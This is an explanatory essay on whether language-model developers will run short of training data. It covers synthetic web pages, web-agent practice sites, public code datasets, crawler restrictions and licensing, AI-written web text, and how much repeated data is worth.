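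This measure of information assumes a reader with unlimited computing power, who could work out every screenshot from the code and would gain nothing from seeing one. Finzi, Qiu and colleagues (2026) argue in *From Entropy to Epiplexity* that this measure is wrong for real models. Their example is AlphaZero, DeepMind's board-game program, which learned only from the rules of each game and from playing against itself. In the classical sense it learned almost nothing, yet it came to play better than any human.

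Finzi and colleagues propose a measure called epiplexity, which depends on the learner's computing power. Suppose we want to describe a dataset as briefly as possible, with a model that runs within a fixed amount of compute and a list of corrections wherever its predictions fail. The length of the model is the data's epiplexity, and the corrections account for the data's randomness. A rough way to estimate epiplexity is to train a model on the data and take the area between its loss curve and its final loss.

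On this account, deterministic processing can create something for a model to learn, depending on the direction of prediction. A browser easily turns code into a picture, but recovering the code from the picture is hard and requires a model to recognize columns, menus and nested boxes. Practising this task can improve a model even though the pairs contain no new facts.

The gain should still have a limit, because once a model has learned the rules that browsers follow and the patterns that designers reuse, more pairs add little to the data's epiplexity. Consistent with this, the WebSight model's loss fell, but its results on unfamiliar websites didn't improve. Finzi and colleagues also caution that high epiplexity doesn't guarantee that what a model learns will help with a particular task.

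The experiments in *WebCode2M* show how much the choice of training pages matters. The developers trained the same 1.3-billion-parameter Pix2Struct model once on an early version of WebSight and once on their own real pages. They scored each generated page from 0 to 1 on visual similarity to the original, and from 0 to 1 on structure, measured as the share of the original's groupings of parent and child tags that the generated page reproduced.

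| Model | Visual, short pages | Visual, long pages | Structure, short pages | Structure, long pages |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pix2Struct, synthetic pairs | 0.42 | 0.38 | 0.06 | 0.04 |
| Pix2Struct, real pairs | 0.78 | 0.65 | 0.35 | 0.15 |
| GPT-4o, no extra training | 0.85 | 0.82 | 0.15 | 0.11 |

The test favours the real pairs because the test pages went through the same cleaning as the training pages, but the difference is still large. WebSight's pages averaged 647 tokens and 19 tags, compared with 5,366 tokens and 184 tags for the real ones. Laurençon and colleagues cite an earlier experiment in which synthetic pages worked better than long, complex real ones. Careful cleaning probably explains much of the difference between the two results.

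OpenAI's GPT-4o, a large general-purpose model, produced the closest visual match without any training on these pairs. The pairs are therefore most useful for making a small model competitive at this one task, and the comparison doesn't show whether billions of them would improve a large model.

### Websites as places to practise

The relationship between code and appearance matters most for agents, which are models that carry out tasks by operating software. An agent that books a train ticket has to recognize the right button on the screen and send the browser the right command. Screenshots can also help systems that look up web pages to answer questions. *PIXELRAG* found that such a system does better with screenshots of the pages than with their extracted text.

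An agent can use a website as a place to try things out, not only as a document to read. Trabucco, Sigurdsson and colleagues built a system called InSTA on this idea. They note that earlier training sets for web agents relied on human demonstrations and covered at most about 200 popular sites, while Common Crawl lists more than 300 million.

*Towards Internet-Scale Training For Agents* (Trabucco, Sigurdsson and colleagues, 2025) describes InSTA, which works in three stages. First, a language model looks at a site's address and either proposes a task or rejects the site as unsafe or unsuitable. This step reduced a million sites to 150,000. Next, an agent tries to complete the task in a real browser. Finally, another language model judges whether the agent succeeded.

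People were worse than language models at inventing tasks. Human testers could complete 89% of the tasks that the best model proposed, compared with 54% of those that human annotators wrote. The annotators did about as well as the models on popular sites but much worse on obscure ones, which make up most of the web.

An agent based on Llama 3.1 70B was judged to have solved 16.7% of the tasks, or about 25,000. The judge's verdicts matched human assessments 82.6% of the time, and up to 93.1% when it was most confident, so some of the tasks counted as solved probably weren't. When human demonstrations were scarce, adding the recordings still improved the accuracy of individual steps, in relative terms, by up to 89.5% on one standard benchmark and 122.1% on another. Agents trained only on all the human demonstrations from these benchmarks did badly on a wide range of real sites, and adding the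 recordings raised their scores there by about 150%.

This is a better argument for an unlimited supply than the one from screenshots. A site can support many tasks, and a developer can get more recordings by spending more compute. If the same proportions held for all 300 million sites, one task per site would give about 7.5 million successful recordings. But the sites supply only the setting, while models write the tasks, attempt them and judge the results. The recordings teach a model how to use websites but add very little to the stock of human writing.

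### From public repositories to training code

Most public code is on GitHub, a website where programmers keep their projects in repositories. A repository holds a project's files and all their earlier versions. Anyone can make a copy, called a fork, and programmers often paste files from other projects into their own, so the total amount of code on GitHub is far larger than the amount of distinct code.

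BigCode, an open research collaboration, released the first large open dataset of code from public repositories, about 3 terabytes, in *The Stack* (2022). According to a summary of *The Stack*, the team downloaded 51.8 billion files from 137 million repositories, but only 5.3 billion of the files were distinct. The team then kept only code under permissive licences, which let others reuse it with few conditions.

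Lozhkov, Li and colleagues built the second version, described in *StarCoder 2 and The Stack v2* (2024), from the archive of Software Heritage, a nonprofit that counted 26 billion distinct source files in its collection in November 2025. They took the latest version of each GitHub repository's main branch and removed repositories with identical contents, which eliminated unmodified forks. They then used MinHash to group nearly identical files and kept one from each group, preferring files from repositories with more stars or forks.

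GitHub's records listed no licence for 97% of the repositories, so the team searched the files for licence texts. They kept permissively licensed code and, unlike in the first version, code with no licence. They left out commercial code and code under copyleft licences, which require anyone who builds on the code to share the result on the same terms.

To exclude files that no person had written, they also deleted files with more than 100,000 lines, files labelled in their first five lines as generated by a program, and files made up mostly of encoded data. For HTML, they kept only files in which visible text made up at least 20% of the code. *UltraData-Code* (2026) describes this combination of steps as usual practice for code datasets.

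The table shows how much remained, in gigabytes. The last row covers 32 popular languages.

| Language | After deduplication | Used for training | Share kept |
|---|---|---|---|
| HTML | 2,420 | 99 | 4% |
| CSS (style code) | 162 | 8 | 5% |
| JavaScript | 1,115 | 200 | 18% |
| Java | 548 | 200 | 36% |
| Python | 233 | 192 | 82% |
| All 32 languages | 6,457 | 1,923 | 30% |

HTML, CSS and JavaScript, the three languages of web pages, made up 57% of the deduplicated code but only 16% of the code used for training. This was partly to balance the data: the team capped HTML at about 100 gigabytes because they expected it to contain ordinary web pages, and capped JavaScript and Java at 200 so that they wouldn't dominate. Still, the team discarded 96% of the HTML despite wanting as much code as possible, which is evidence against counting page code at full value.

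The result was 775 billion tokens of code. GitHub's discussions, which Gwern had argued were also valuable, added far less text. The team started with about 300 million pull requests, in which programmers propose and debate changes, and got 20 billion tokens from them. Bug reports and their comments added another 11 billion. With documentation, scientific papers and other related text, the full training set came to 913 billion tokens.

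### How fast the stock is growing

The Stack v3, released in 2026, is much larger. Hugging Face reports that it contains 113.7 terabytes from 224 million GitHub repositories as of August 2025, with a training subset of 15.9 terabytes, or 4.9 trillion tokens. The training subset alone is more than six times the 0.8 trillion tokens that Educating Silicon gave in 2024 as an upper limit for public code.

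Most of the increase came from counting more of the data that already existed, as with the forecasts for text. *Fresh Data for Coding Models*, an article from DeepLearning.AI, puts the second version at 67.5 terabytes and its training subset at about 550 billion tokens. The archive grew 1.7-fold between the two versions and the training subset grew ninefold, so the developers kept about five times as many tokens per terabyte.

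The same article gives 6.4 terabytes for the first version, but that figure covers only permissively licensed code, so using it would greatly overstate the growth of public code. The BigCode team had downloaded 92 terabytes in all, so the total grew by about 23% between 2022 and August 2025, or roughly 7% a year. This is only a rough rate, because the two collections may have counted duplicates and large files differently. Software Heritage's collection has grown faster, from 26 billion distinct files in November 2025 to the 30.2 billion cited a year later. Both rates are far below the doubling every year that demand would require.

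Many of those 30.2 billion files are versions of one another. Chopra (2026), in *Git History Is a Pangenome*, measured how much code a repository's history contains beyond its current files. In a random sample of 306 active repositories, a typical repository's history was 19 times as large as its current code. In 25 older projects with long histories, it was 89 times as large. But an edit usually changes only a few lines, so nine in ten tokens in a changed file had existed before the change.

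Removing exact copies doesn't eliminate this repetition, because no two versions are identical. When Chopra ran BigCode's MinHash program on the full histories, the remaining text was only about twice the size of the current code. If that held for all the repositories in The Stack v3, including their histories would increase the total from 4.9 trillion tokens to about 10 trillion, compared with 93 trillion before deduplication. The 10 trillion estimate is probably too high, because the sample excluded projects with fewer than 200 saved changes, and most public repositories have far fewer.

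Deduplicating histories can also make the data worse. The program kept whichever version of a file it read first, so for about half of the files it kept an older version instead of the current one, possibly with bugs since fixed. Sorting the versions from newest to oldest raised the share of current versions to 94%.

Old versions are still useful for teaching a model how programmers change code. Developers can train the model on each change and a few lines around it. *daVinci-Dev* (2026) turned about 10 million pull requests into 68.6 billion tokens of this kind. That is useful for training coding agents, but small compared with the trillions of tokens in a pretraining dataset.

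### How much code recent models use

Most disclosed figures for 2025 and 2026 are far below 4.9 trillion tokens, because developers filter more strictly or accept fewer licences.

*Common Corpus* (2025) kept 283 billion tokens from the first two versions of The Stack after checking licences and quality. *daVinci-LLM* (2026) crawled GitHub directly and got 187 billion tokens from repositories with at least ten stars. It added 220 billion from an Nvidia dataset after removing the overlap. *Scaling Laws for Code* (Luo, Zheng and colleagues, 2025) took 1.2 trillion tokens from an open project called OpenCoder, then balanced the programming languages.

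The largest figure is the 2.1 trillion tokens of code that the model in *A Sovereign, Open-Source Foundation Model for German and English* (2026) trained on in its first phase. This total counts real code three times and model-written code twice.

| Dataset or model | Code tokens | What the figure counts |
|---|---|---|
| Common Corpus | 0.28 trillion | Openly licensed code after filtering |
| daVinci-LLM | 0.41 trillion | Real code only |
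| StarCoder2, largest model | 0.78 trillion | Permissively licensed and unlicensed code |
| OpenCoder data | 1.2 trillion | Deduplicated and filtered GitHub code |
| German–English model | 2.1 trillion | Real and model-written code, with repeats |
| The Stack v3 | 4.9 trillion | Training subset |

daVinci-LLM used 4.28 trillion tokens of web text, more than ten times the amount of real code it used. The Stack v3 is about the same size as the 4.4-trillion-token human-written part of Nemotron-CC, so open code and strictly filtered English web text are now available in similar amounts. Developers could get much more text by loosening their filters, up to the roughly 100 trillion distinct tokens that Villalobos and colleagues consider usable, but there is no comparable reserve of public code.

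Ordinary web pages also contain code, in tutorials and answers to programmers' questions. *Mellum2 Technical Report* (2026) lists such pages from Common Crawl among the sources for its corpus of 10.6 trillion tokens. Better parsers should recover more of this code.

### Whether code runs short before text

Models that specialize in code were already short of training data by early 2024. Lozhkov and colleagues wanted to train their largest StarCoder2 model, which has 15 billion parameters, on 4.1 trillion tokens, but they had only 913 billion, even with the related text. They therefore went through the data about four and a half times. Their two smaller models made about five passes each.

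Code models also seem to need more data for their size. Luo and colleagues fitted scaling laws to 117 models trained on code, then tested the predictions with three larger runs, each using 5.36 × 10^21 FLOP. The loss was lowest at 150 tokens per parameter (0.2538), compared with 0.2568 at 20 and 0.2585 at 424. They attribute the higher optimal ratio to repetition in code, since a model soon learns the common patterns and then needs many tokens to come across anything new.

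The differences in loss are small, about 1% between 20 and 150 tokens per parameter, so a developer who is short of code loses little by training a larger model on less of it. But if 150 is the right ratio, the formula from the first section, rearranged to C = 6D²/r, shows how soon a model trained only on code would need all of The Stack v3:

C = 6 × (4.9 trillion)² / 150 ≈ 10^24 FLOP

A run of 10^26 FLOP would need 50 trillion tokens, ten times as many as the dataset contains. The best ratio in the fitted law also rises with compute, which would widen the gap.

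Luo and colleagues repeated all 117 runs with two mixtures of code and ordinary text. A moderate amount of text improved the models' predictions of code when code was scarce, but hurt them with larger budgets. Transfer from code to other tasks looks more promising. *Common Corpus* cites several studies in which training on code improved reasoning in ordinary language and mathematics. This supports Gwern's view that code is useful beyond programming, and gives developers of general models a reason to want more of it.

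Developers of general models will run out of code before text if code makes up a larger share of their training data than of the supply. The supply is about 5% code, with 4.9 trillion tokens of code and 100 trillion of usable text. Code made up nearly 9% of the real code and web text in daVinci-LLM. If other developers used the same mixture and allowed five passes over everything, code would run out when training runs reached about 280 trillion tokens, and text at about 550 trillion. With datasets growing 2.4-fold a year, code would run out about nine months before text. If developers used the stricter OpenCoder selection instead of The Stack v3, code would run out more than two years before text.

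Private code could postpone this, since Educating Silicon estimated that all the code ever written amounts to 10 to 30 trillion tokens. But individual company repositories are small. *CIDR* (2026) describes a collection of industrial software in which 905 repositories yielded 296 million tokens, after its developers capped each project's contribution. At that rate, a trillion tokens would take about 3 million repositories, and their owners would have to give permission.

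Developers have so far found it easier to make more out of public code. The German–English model also trained on model-written reviews, explanations, rewrites and translations of real programs, taken from an Nvidia dataset. Mellum2's developers found that such material complements real code well, particularly in smaller models. Code also has an advantage over prose because developers can run a generated program to check whether it works.

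## Whether new human text will stay available

The forecast that developers will be using all public human text around 2028 assumes that the stock grows by 0% to 10% a year and that crawlers can keep collecting it. Villalobos and colleagues based that range on several rough indicators. Internet traffic had been growing by 24% a year, but most traffic comes from people reading or watching. The number of internet users was growing by only 2% to 4% a year, and the average user did not seem to be writing more.

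Even at the top of that range, four years of growth would delay full use by only about five months. Restrictions on access could matter more, because blocking crawlers can make a site's old pages unavailable as well as its new ones.

### How robots.txt works

A site's owner can place a text file called robots.txt at the top level of the site. It contains groups of rules, each addressed to a crawler by name:

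```
User-agent: GPTBot
Disallow: /

User-agent: *
Disallow: /drafts/
```

With these rules, the site owner asks GPTBot, which collects training data for OpenAI, to stay away from the whole site. The asterisk covers every crawler not named in another group, and the owner asks those crawlers to avoid only the drafts folder. AI companies give crawlers different names for different purposes, so an owner can refuse GPTBot and still admit OAI-SearchBot, OpenAI's search crawler.

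A compliant crawler reads a site's robots.txt file first and skips whatever it forbids. But the file doesn't stop a crawler that ignores it, because an ordinary web server sends public pages to any program that requests them. *AI Crawler Access for AEO and GEO* (Mehri, Ebadi and colleagues, 2026) quotes the technical standard's statement that the rules "are not a form of access authorization".

The best-known crawlers do seem to obey websites' restrictions. Bouchaud and Ramaciotti (2025), in *Web Crawler Restrictions, AI Training Datasets & Political Biases*, cite two studies in which the crawlers of OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and Common Crawl did so. They also point out that a site may block GPTBot but admit the crawler that fetches pages at a ChatGPT user's request. Text from the site can still appear in a conversation that ends up in training data.

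### Restrictions since 2023

The Data Provenance Initiative, a group of researchers who audit AI training data, measured how quickly websites began to restrict the use of their text. For *Consent in Crisis* (2024), Longpre, Mahari and colleagues examined 14,000 domains that had supplied text to three widely used datasets, C4, RefinedWeb and Dolma. They took the 2,000 largest sources of each dataset, which came to nearly 4,000 different domains, and added 10,000 at random from the domains found in all three. They used the Wayback Machine, an archive of old web pages, to track each site's robots.txt and terms of service from 2016 to April 2024.

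A domain's tokens counted as restricted if its robots.txt completely barred at least one of seven organizations, including OpenAI, Google and Common Crawl. Within about a year, the restricted share rose from about 1% of all tokens to between 5% and 7%. In the largest sources, it rose from under 3% to between 20% and 33%, and it reached nearly 45% for the news sites in that group.

No single organization lost that much, because the count includes domains that refused only one of the seven. Among C4's largest sources, OpenAI could not collect 25.9% of the tokens, Common Crawl 13.3% and Meta 4.1%. Terms of service were much stricter, restricting the use of 45% to 55% of tokens in some way. Longpre and colleagues note that most crawlers ignore such terms, although site owners may be able to enforce them in court.

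They forecast that sites would restrict another 2% to 4% of all tokens by April 2025. Fan, Sabolčec and colleagues (2025) found in *Can Performant LLMs Be Ethical?* that obeying the robots.txt files in force in January 2025 would remove 8% of the tokens in FineWeb-Edu, which suggests the forecast was about right.

Later surveys found large differences between kinds of site. Bouchaud and Ramaciotti checked the million most visited sites in August and September 2025. *Is Misinformation More Open?* (Steinacker-Olsztyn, Gosain and Dao, 2025) compared reputable news sites with misinformation sites. Mehri and colleagues, who run a company that measures visibility in AI search, examined software startups in October 2026.

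| Sites | Crawlers refused | Share refusing |
|---|---|---|
| Top million | GPTBot | 10.6% |
| Top thousand | GPTBot | 25.2% |
| Shopping sites | GPTBot | 4.0% |
| News outlets | GPTBot | 34.2% |
| Reputable news sites | At least one AI crawler | 60.0% |
| Misinformation sites | At least one AI crawler | 9.1% |
| Software startups | At least one training crawler | 3.2% |

Publishers that earn money from their writing often refuse crawlers, while companies that want customers to find them rarely do, so a crawler that respects refusals loses more journalism than marketing. But Bouchaud and Ramaciotti found no fall in the educational quality of new crawls. The share of FineWeb that passed FineWeb-Edu's filter rose from 8.3% before 2022 to 9.7% afterwards. Some of the increase may come from chatbot text, whose explanatory style could suit the filter.

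### What obeying the restrictions costs

Fan and colleagues trained two models of 1.5 billion parameters on 100 billion tokens each. The model trained on the full FineWeb-Edu averaged 42.5% on ten general benchmarks, and the one trained on a version without the sites that refused AI crawlers averaged 42.8%. A third model, whose training data also excluded 1,158 news publishers, scored 42.6%.

One reason is that other sites republish articles, so removing the sites that refused crawlers reduced the share of documents containing a long passage from the *New York Times* by only a quarter. The second model did do worse on facts from tables and lists and at rejecting misleading claims. In a separate test, leaving out medical publishers reduced the model's medical knowledge.

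Each model used only a small part of the available data, so neither ran short. The experiment tested whether the missing text was unusually valuable, but not what happens when a training run needs all the text there is. For that, the forecast's growth rate gives a rough answer. If developers lose a share x of their text, full use arrives sooner by

t = ln(1/(1 − x)) / ln(2.4) years

| Text lost | Share | Full use arrives sooner by |
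|---|---|---|
| All robots.txt restrictions, April 2024 | 7% | 1 month |
| Robots.txt restrictions at the rate of the largest sources | 33% | 5 months |
| All restrictions in terms of service | 55% | 11 months |

These figures hold only if developers also delete text they collected before a site refused crawlers. *Apertus* (2025) reports doing this for an open Swiss model. Common Crawl checks robots.txt only when it visits a page, and keeps what it collected earlier. For developers who use its archive, the restrictions mainly remove recent text.

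### Blocking and charging crawlers

Cloudflare, an internet infrastructure company, relays traffic between websites and their visitors, so it can enforce a website owner's decision to refuse a crawler. If it recognizes the crawler, it can withhold the page. More than 20% of web domains use its network, according to Lee and Becker's *Your site, your rules*.

In July 2025 Cloudflare introduced a one-click block on AI crawlers and a marketplace called Pay Per Crawl, where site owners can charge crawlers for access. Cloudflare (2025) reported that by September more than 3.8 million domains were using its robots.txt service to refuse AI training on their content.

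Lee and Becker announced a stricter policy in July 2026. From 15 September, Cloudflare would by default block training crawlers from pages with advertisements on all domains new to its network. Customers who blocked training would also block crawlers that collect pages for both search and training, such as Googlebot, so their pages could disappear from Google's search results.

On the day the policy was due to start, Cloudflare began letting site owners refuse training while still admitting mixed crawlers for search (Southern, 2026, *Cloudflare Lets Sites Disallow AI Training Without Blocking Googlebot*). Google and Apple honour the refusal, but Bing's support for it in robots.txt was still pending. Owners who admit mixed crawlers this way again rely on the search company's promise about how it uses their pages.

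Cloudflare also planned to pay publishers when their work shapes an AI answer, according to *Cloudflare gives AI crawlers a September deadline to pay up* (Constantin, 2026). These payments would be for text used in answers rather than text sold for pretraining.

### Licences, lawsuits and printed books

Some publishers sell AI developers access to their text. Bouchaud and Ramaciotti found that, because of licensing agreements, the *Wall Street Journal*, *Le Monde* and several other newspapers allowed OpenAI's crawlers but blocked its competitors'. Such deals keep text available, but only to the companies that pay. The forecasts, however, treat public text as one stock that any developer can use.

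Reddit's revenue gives some idea of the price. In *Stack Overflow drops to 1,442 questions in July*, PPC Land reports that Reddit earned $36 million from data licences in one quarter. Villalobos and colleagues estimate that Reddit has about 0.6 trillion tokens of text, so at that rate it earns about $240 million a year per trillion tokens. If every site earned as much per token, licences for the roughly 100 trillion distinct usable tokens on the web would cost AI companies $24 billion a year. The largest companies might be able to afford that, but few others could.

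Reddit also sued Anthropic in June 2025 over alleged unauthorized training. Judges issued two important rulings on books that month. In one, *Bartz v. Anthropic*, Judge William Alsup held that training on books was fair use, an exception in American copyright law that allows some copying without permission. He also accepted Anthropic's practice of buying millions of printed books, cutting off their bindings and scanning the pages. But he held that Anthropic had no right to build a permanent library from pirated copies. The company later settled for $1.5 billion, or about $3,000 for each of roughly 500,000 books.

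Two days after Alsup's ruling, Judge Vince Chhabria ruled for Meta in *Kadrey v. Meta*, largely because the authors had offered too little evidence that its models harmed the market for their books. In February 2025, another judge had rejected a fair-use defence from Ross Intelligence, which had used a competitor's legal summaries to build a search tool. All three rulings came from trial courts and do not bind other courts.

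The Anthropic case made the source of a book matter more than its use in training, and buying books is far cheaper than settling over pirated ones. Digital books sampled in the forecast paper average about 140,000 tokens each, so a trillion tokens takes about 7 million books. Buying second-hand copies at $10 each would cost $70 million before scanning, compared with $21 billion at the settlement's rate. However, books cannot postpone full use for long, because even the estimated 21 trillion tokens in all the books ever published would cover less than three months of growth in training data.

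### Fewer public questions

Programmers used to post their problems on Stack Overflow, a public question-and-answer site, and other programmers answered them. PPC Land gives the number of new questions from the site's public database:

| Period | New questions |
|---|---|
| 2016, the peak year | 2,183,926 |
| 2022 | 1,336,266 |
| 2023 | 788,512 |
| 2024 | 398,648 |
| 2025 | 108,981 |
| January to July 2026 | 12,322 |

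In July 2026 people asked 1,442 questions, compared with 207,204 in March 2014, the busiest month. The database omits deleted questions, and older questions have had more time to be deleted, so the actual decline was probably larger.

The decline began long before generative AI, as Poleg notes in *Questions Humans Still Ask*, which tracks the same trend through a separate official data feed. Many users also disliked the site's strict moderation. But the number of questions fell by 39% in the six years to 2022 and by 92% in the next three, so chatbots probably caused most of the recent fall.

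The lost text is tiny in volume. Stack Overflow holds about 24 million questions and 36 million answers. At 300 tokens each, they total 18 billion tokens, about a thousandth of what Llama 3 trained on. But public datasets are losing a record of people solving problems with new software. Programmers now describe many of those problems to chatbots, so the companies that run the chatbots may receive more of this text than Stack Overflow ever did.

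### How much of the new text is human

Counting new pages also overstates the growth of human writing. For *How Much of the Internet Is Written With AI?*, a Pew Research Center study, Bestvater, Smith and colleagues (2026) took 10,000 English pages from each of 49 Common Crawl archives covering January 2021 to July 2026. They ran the text through Open Pangram, a model that scores how far a text appears to be AI-written, and flagged pages scoring at least 0.2 out of 1.

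In the July 2026 sample, 10% of all pages were flagged as AI-written, as were 35% of those dated after ChatGPT's release in November 2022. The second figure is less certain because only 10% to 15% of pages carry a date in their code, and those pages may not be typical. A separate study of the Internet Archive also found 35% for new websites. In early 2026, the flagged share was about 9% on .com domains but only around 1% on .edu and .gov domains.

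The detector is more reliable for totals than for single pages. It flagged about 1% of pages from before ChatGPT, nearly all of which must have been written by people. This false-positive rate is small compared with 10%, but it doesn't measure how many AI-written pages the detector misses.

The Pew Research Center also ran 62,370 pages through a commercial detector from the same company, and the two models agreed on 96% of them. But most pages are human-written, so the models would often agree by chance. The reported kappa of 0.61, a measure of agreement beyond chance, implies that random flagging at the same rates would have produced about 90% agreement. If both models flagged similar numbers of pages, each classified as human-written more than a third of the pages that the other flagged.

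A developer who wants only human text could therefore use a detector without losing much human text, but would probably still let in a good deal of AI writing. Whether that AI writing harms a model is a separate question from how much human text remains.

### Paying people to write

AI companies also pay doctors, lawyers, programmers and other experts to write problems, model answers and corrections. Villalobos and colleagues calculated what it would take to expand the general supply this way. If 10 million people each wrote 40 words a minute for eight hours a day, they would produce about 70 trillion words a year:

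10 million × 40 × 480 × 365 ≈ 70 trillion

That is nearly 90 trillion tokens, close to the amount of distinct usable text on the web, and the wages would come to hundreds of billions of dollars. The figure is optimistic because it allows no days off and assumes a typing speed of 40 words a minute, which leaves no time for thought. Even that much text would delay full use by only about nine months.

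Expert writing costs much more per word. At $50 an hour and the same typing speed, a billion dollars would buy about 60 billion tokens, less than half a percent of Llama 3's training data. Paid experts are useful where a small amount of text teaches a particular skill, but they can't supply the trillions of tokens that pretraining needs.

### Text that is not public

People write far more in private than these writers could produce. Closed platforms and messaging apps each hold on the order of a quadrillion (1,000 trillion) tokens. Villalobos and colleagues assumed that three billion Facebook users each write one post and five comments a month, which comes to roughly 10 trillion tokens a year.

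Messages add up faster. Meta's apps carried 100 billion messages a day in 2020, and messages in one WhatsApp sample averaged 5.66 words. Villalobos and colleagues converted that average to 4.5 tokens per message, or 165 trillion tokens a year, but they multiplied by 0.8 words per token when they should have divided. Dividing gives about seven tokens per message and 260 trillion a year. At either rate, a quadrillion tokens would accumulate within about six years.

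Much of this text would teach a model little. A six-word message often makes sense only to someone who knows the people and what they said before, and Villalobos and colleagues expect social media posts to be of much lower quality than web pages. Training on private messages would also violate the senders' privacy, and it may be impossible even for the company that carries them. WhatsApp, for example, encrypts messages so that only the sender and recipient can read them. Public posts are easier to use, and Meta already trains its models on those from Facebook and Instagram, an advantage its competitors don't have.

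## How far the same data can be reused

When new text is hard to get, developers can train on the same text more than once. Villalobos and colleagues allowed for up to five epochs, or passes through the data, in their forecast, so their effective stock of 300 trillion tokens contains only about 100 trillion distinct ones. If models could keep learning from the same text for dozens or hundreds of epochs, the stock would last years longer.

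### The four-epoch result

Until 2023, developers trained most large language models on each document only once, and some researchers advised against repeating data. To measure how much repetition harms performance, Muennighoff, Rush and colleagues (2023), in *Scaling Data-Constrained Language Models*, trained more than 400 models of 10 million to 8.7 billion parameters on parts of C4.

One set of runs held model size and compute fixed and varied only how much of the text was distinct. The largest model was trained with either one pass over 178 billion tokens or four passes over 44 billion of them. The run with repeated data ended with a loss only 0.5% higher. On 19 language tasks, models with 4.2 billion parameters did about equally well with up to four passes, and worse with more.

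To describe the results, Muennighoff and colleagues replaced D in the Chinchilla law with an effective number of tokens, D':

D' = U + U·R*(1 − e^(−R/R*))

U is the number of distinct tokens and R the number of repeats, which is one less than the number of epochs. R* is a constant fitted to the experiments, about 15. The formula assumes that a token loses roughly a fifteenth of its remaining value each time the model sees it again. For four epochs, R is 3:

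D'/U = 1 + 15 × (1 − e^(−3/15)) ≈ 3.7

Four epochs are therefore worth about 3.7 times the distinct data, 7% less than if all the text were new. As R grows, the exponential term shrinks to zero, so no number of epochs is worth more than 1 + 15 = 16 times the distinct data.

| Epochs | Total value, in multiples of the distinct data | Value added by the last epoch |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 2.0 | 0.97 |
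| 4 | 3.7 | 0.85 |
| 5 | 4.5 | 0.79 |
| 10 | 7.8 | 0.57 |
| 16 | 10.5 | 0.38 |
| 40 | 14.9 | 0.08 |

Muennighoff and colleagues also found that Python code could make up half of the training data without lowering scores on language tasks. They suggested adding enough code to double a dataset and then repeating it four times, which gives eight times as many tokens. This works for a small dataset, but the 4.9 trillion tokens of public code in The Stack v3 are too few to double 100 trillion tokens of text.

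### Why repetition eventually does harm

In this formula, extra epochs eventually stop helping but never make the model worse. But real models overfit, meaning that their loss on the training text keeps falling while their loss on unseen text starts to rise. In *Demystifying Training-Time Augmentation for Data-Constrained Language Model Pretraining*, Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2026) trained a model with 150 million parameters on 75 million tokens for 100 epochs. Its loss on unseen text was lowest after 16 epochs and rose for the rest of the run.

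A model can reduce its training loss by learning patterns that hold across many documents, or by memorizing individual documents. Memorizing a document rarely helps during the first epoch, because the next document is different, but it helps a great deal once the documents repeat. The model then starts to rely on accidental details, such as an unusual name that happened to come before a particular phrase, and this makes its predictions worse on new text.

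Lovelace, Belardi and colleagues (2026), in *Prescriptive Scaling Laws for Data Constrained Training*, added a term for this damage to the Chinchilla law:

L = E + A/N^a + B/D^b + P·R·N/U

Here D counts every token the model processes, including repeats, and P measures how easily a given training method overfits. The damage grows with the number of repeats and with the number of parameters per distinct token, since a large model has more room to memorize a small dataset. Lovelace and colleagues fitted the law to hundreds of models with up to a billion parameters. Even this simple version predicted losses better than the earlier formula, including on the earlier paper's published runs.

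The two papers also gave opposite advice on how to spend extra compute. Muennighoff and colleagues recommended mostly training for more epochs, while Lovelace and colleagues recommended larger models and, beyond a certain budget, fewer epochs. Lovelace and colleagues traced the disagreement to the constants in the earlier analysis, which came from Hoffmann and colleagues' data and fitted the new one-epoch runs poorly. Once the constants are refitted, the two analyses agree. In a test with 500 million distinct tokens and 2 × 10^19 FLOP, a model of 950 million parameters trained for seven epochs, as the earlier advice suggested, had a perplexity of 19.3, compared with 17.7 for the newer advice's 2.2 billion parameters and three epochs.

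A rising loss doesn't immediately make a model worse at tasks. In *Diffusion Language Models are Super Data Learners*, Ni, Liu and colleagues (2025) followed a billion-parameter model through 64 epochs. After its loss began to rise, the model became overconfident and gave lower probabilities to both right and wrong answers, but the gap between those probabilities kept widening. Its scores on multiple-choice tests therefore kept improving for a while.

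### Measuring the value of a repeated token

A fitted formula can hide errors in the value it assigns to repeated tokens. Chai and Xiong (2026), in *What Is a Repeated Token Worth?*, measured that value directly. For each model size, they recorded the loss after one epoch on different amounts of fresh text. They could then look up how much fresh text gave the same loss as a repeated run. Suppose that four epochs on 1 billion tokens give the same loss as one epoch on 3.4 billion. The 3 billion repeated tokens then lowered the loss as much as 2.4 billion more fresh tokens would have, so each is worth 0.8 of a fresh token.

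A token in the second epoch was worth between 0.87 and 1.02 of a fresh one. With more epochs the average value of repeated tokens fell, and it reached one half after about

2.7 × (D/N)^0.24 epochs

where D/N is the total number of training tokens per parameter. This gives about 5.5 epochs at the Chinchilla ratio of 20 tokens per parameter and about 10 at a ratio of 300. Under the 2023 formula, the average doesn't fall to one half until about 25 epochs.

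Muennighoff and colleagues probably overestimate the value of heavy repetition, because they left most of the overfitted runs out of the data used to fit their formula. Chai and Xiong probably underestimate it, because they trained without the usual safeguards against memorization. The two estimates are much closer at four epochs. In a separate set of runs on 1 billion distinct tokens, a repeated token was worth 0.81 of a fresh one for a model with 59 million parameters and 0.59 for a model with 1 billion. Four epochs were therefore worth 3.4 times the distinct data for the smaller model and 2.8 times for the larger one, compared with 3.7 times in the formula.

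A 127-million-parameter model trained on a billion tokens reached its lowest loss after about 15 epochs, while a 2-billion-parameter model trained on the same tokens did so after fewer than four. But when Chai and Xiong increased the amount of text in proportion to model size, the best number of epochs stayed between 3.7 and 4.4 for models from 23 million to 1.2 billion parameters. The second result is more relevant to large training runs, since developers who follow the Chinchilla rule increase model size and data together.

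Code tolerated less repetition than web text because it is more predictable. In the same experiment, models trained on GitHub code did best at around three epochs and were worse after 12 than after one, while models trained on web text were still better after 12 than after one. The earlier estimate, that code would run out about nine months before text, allowed for five passes over both, so it probably overstated how long code would last.

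The order of the repeats also matters. Going through the whole dataset several times worked far better than repeating each part many times before moving on to the next.

### Regularization and ensembles

Regularization methods discourage memorization. The most common is weight decay, which shrinks every parameter slightly at each training step. Training keeps restoring parameters that help with many documents, but a parameter that only records a detail of one document fades before that document is repeated. Developers usually set weight decay to 0.1, following GPT-3.

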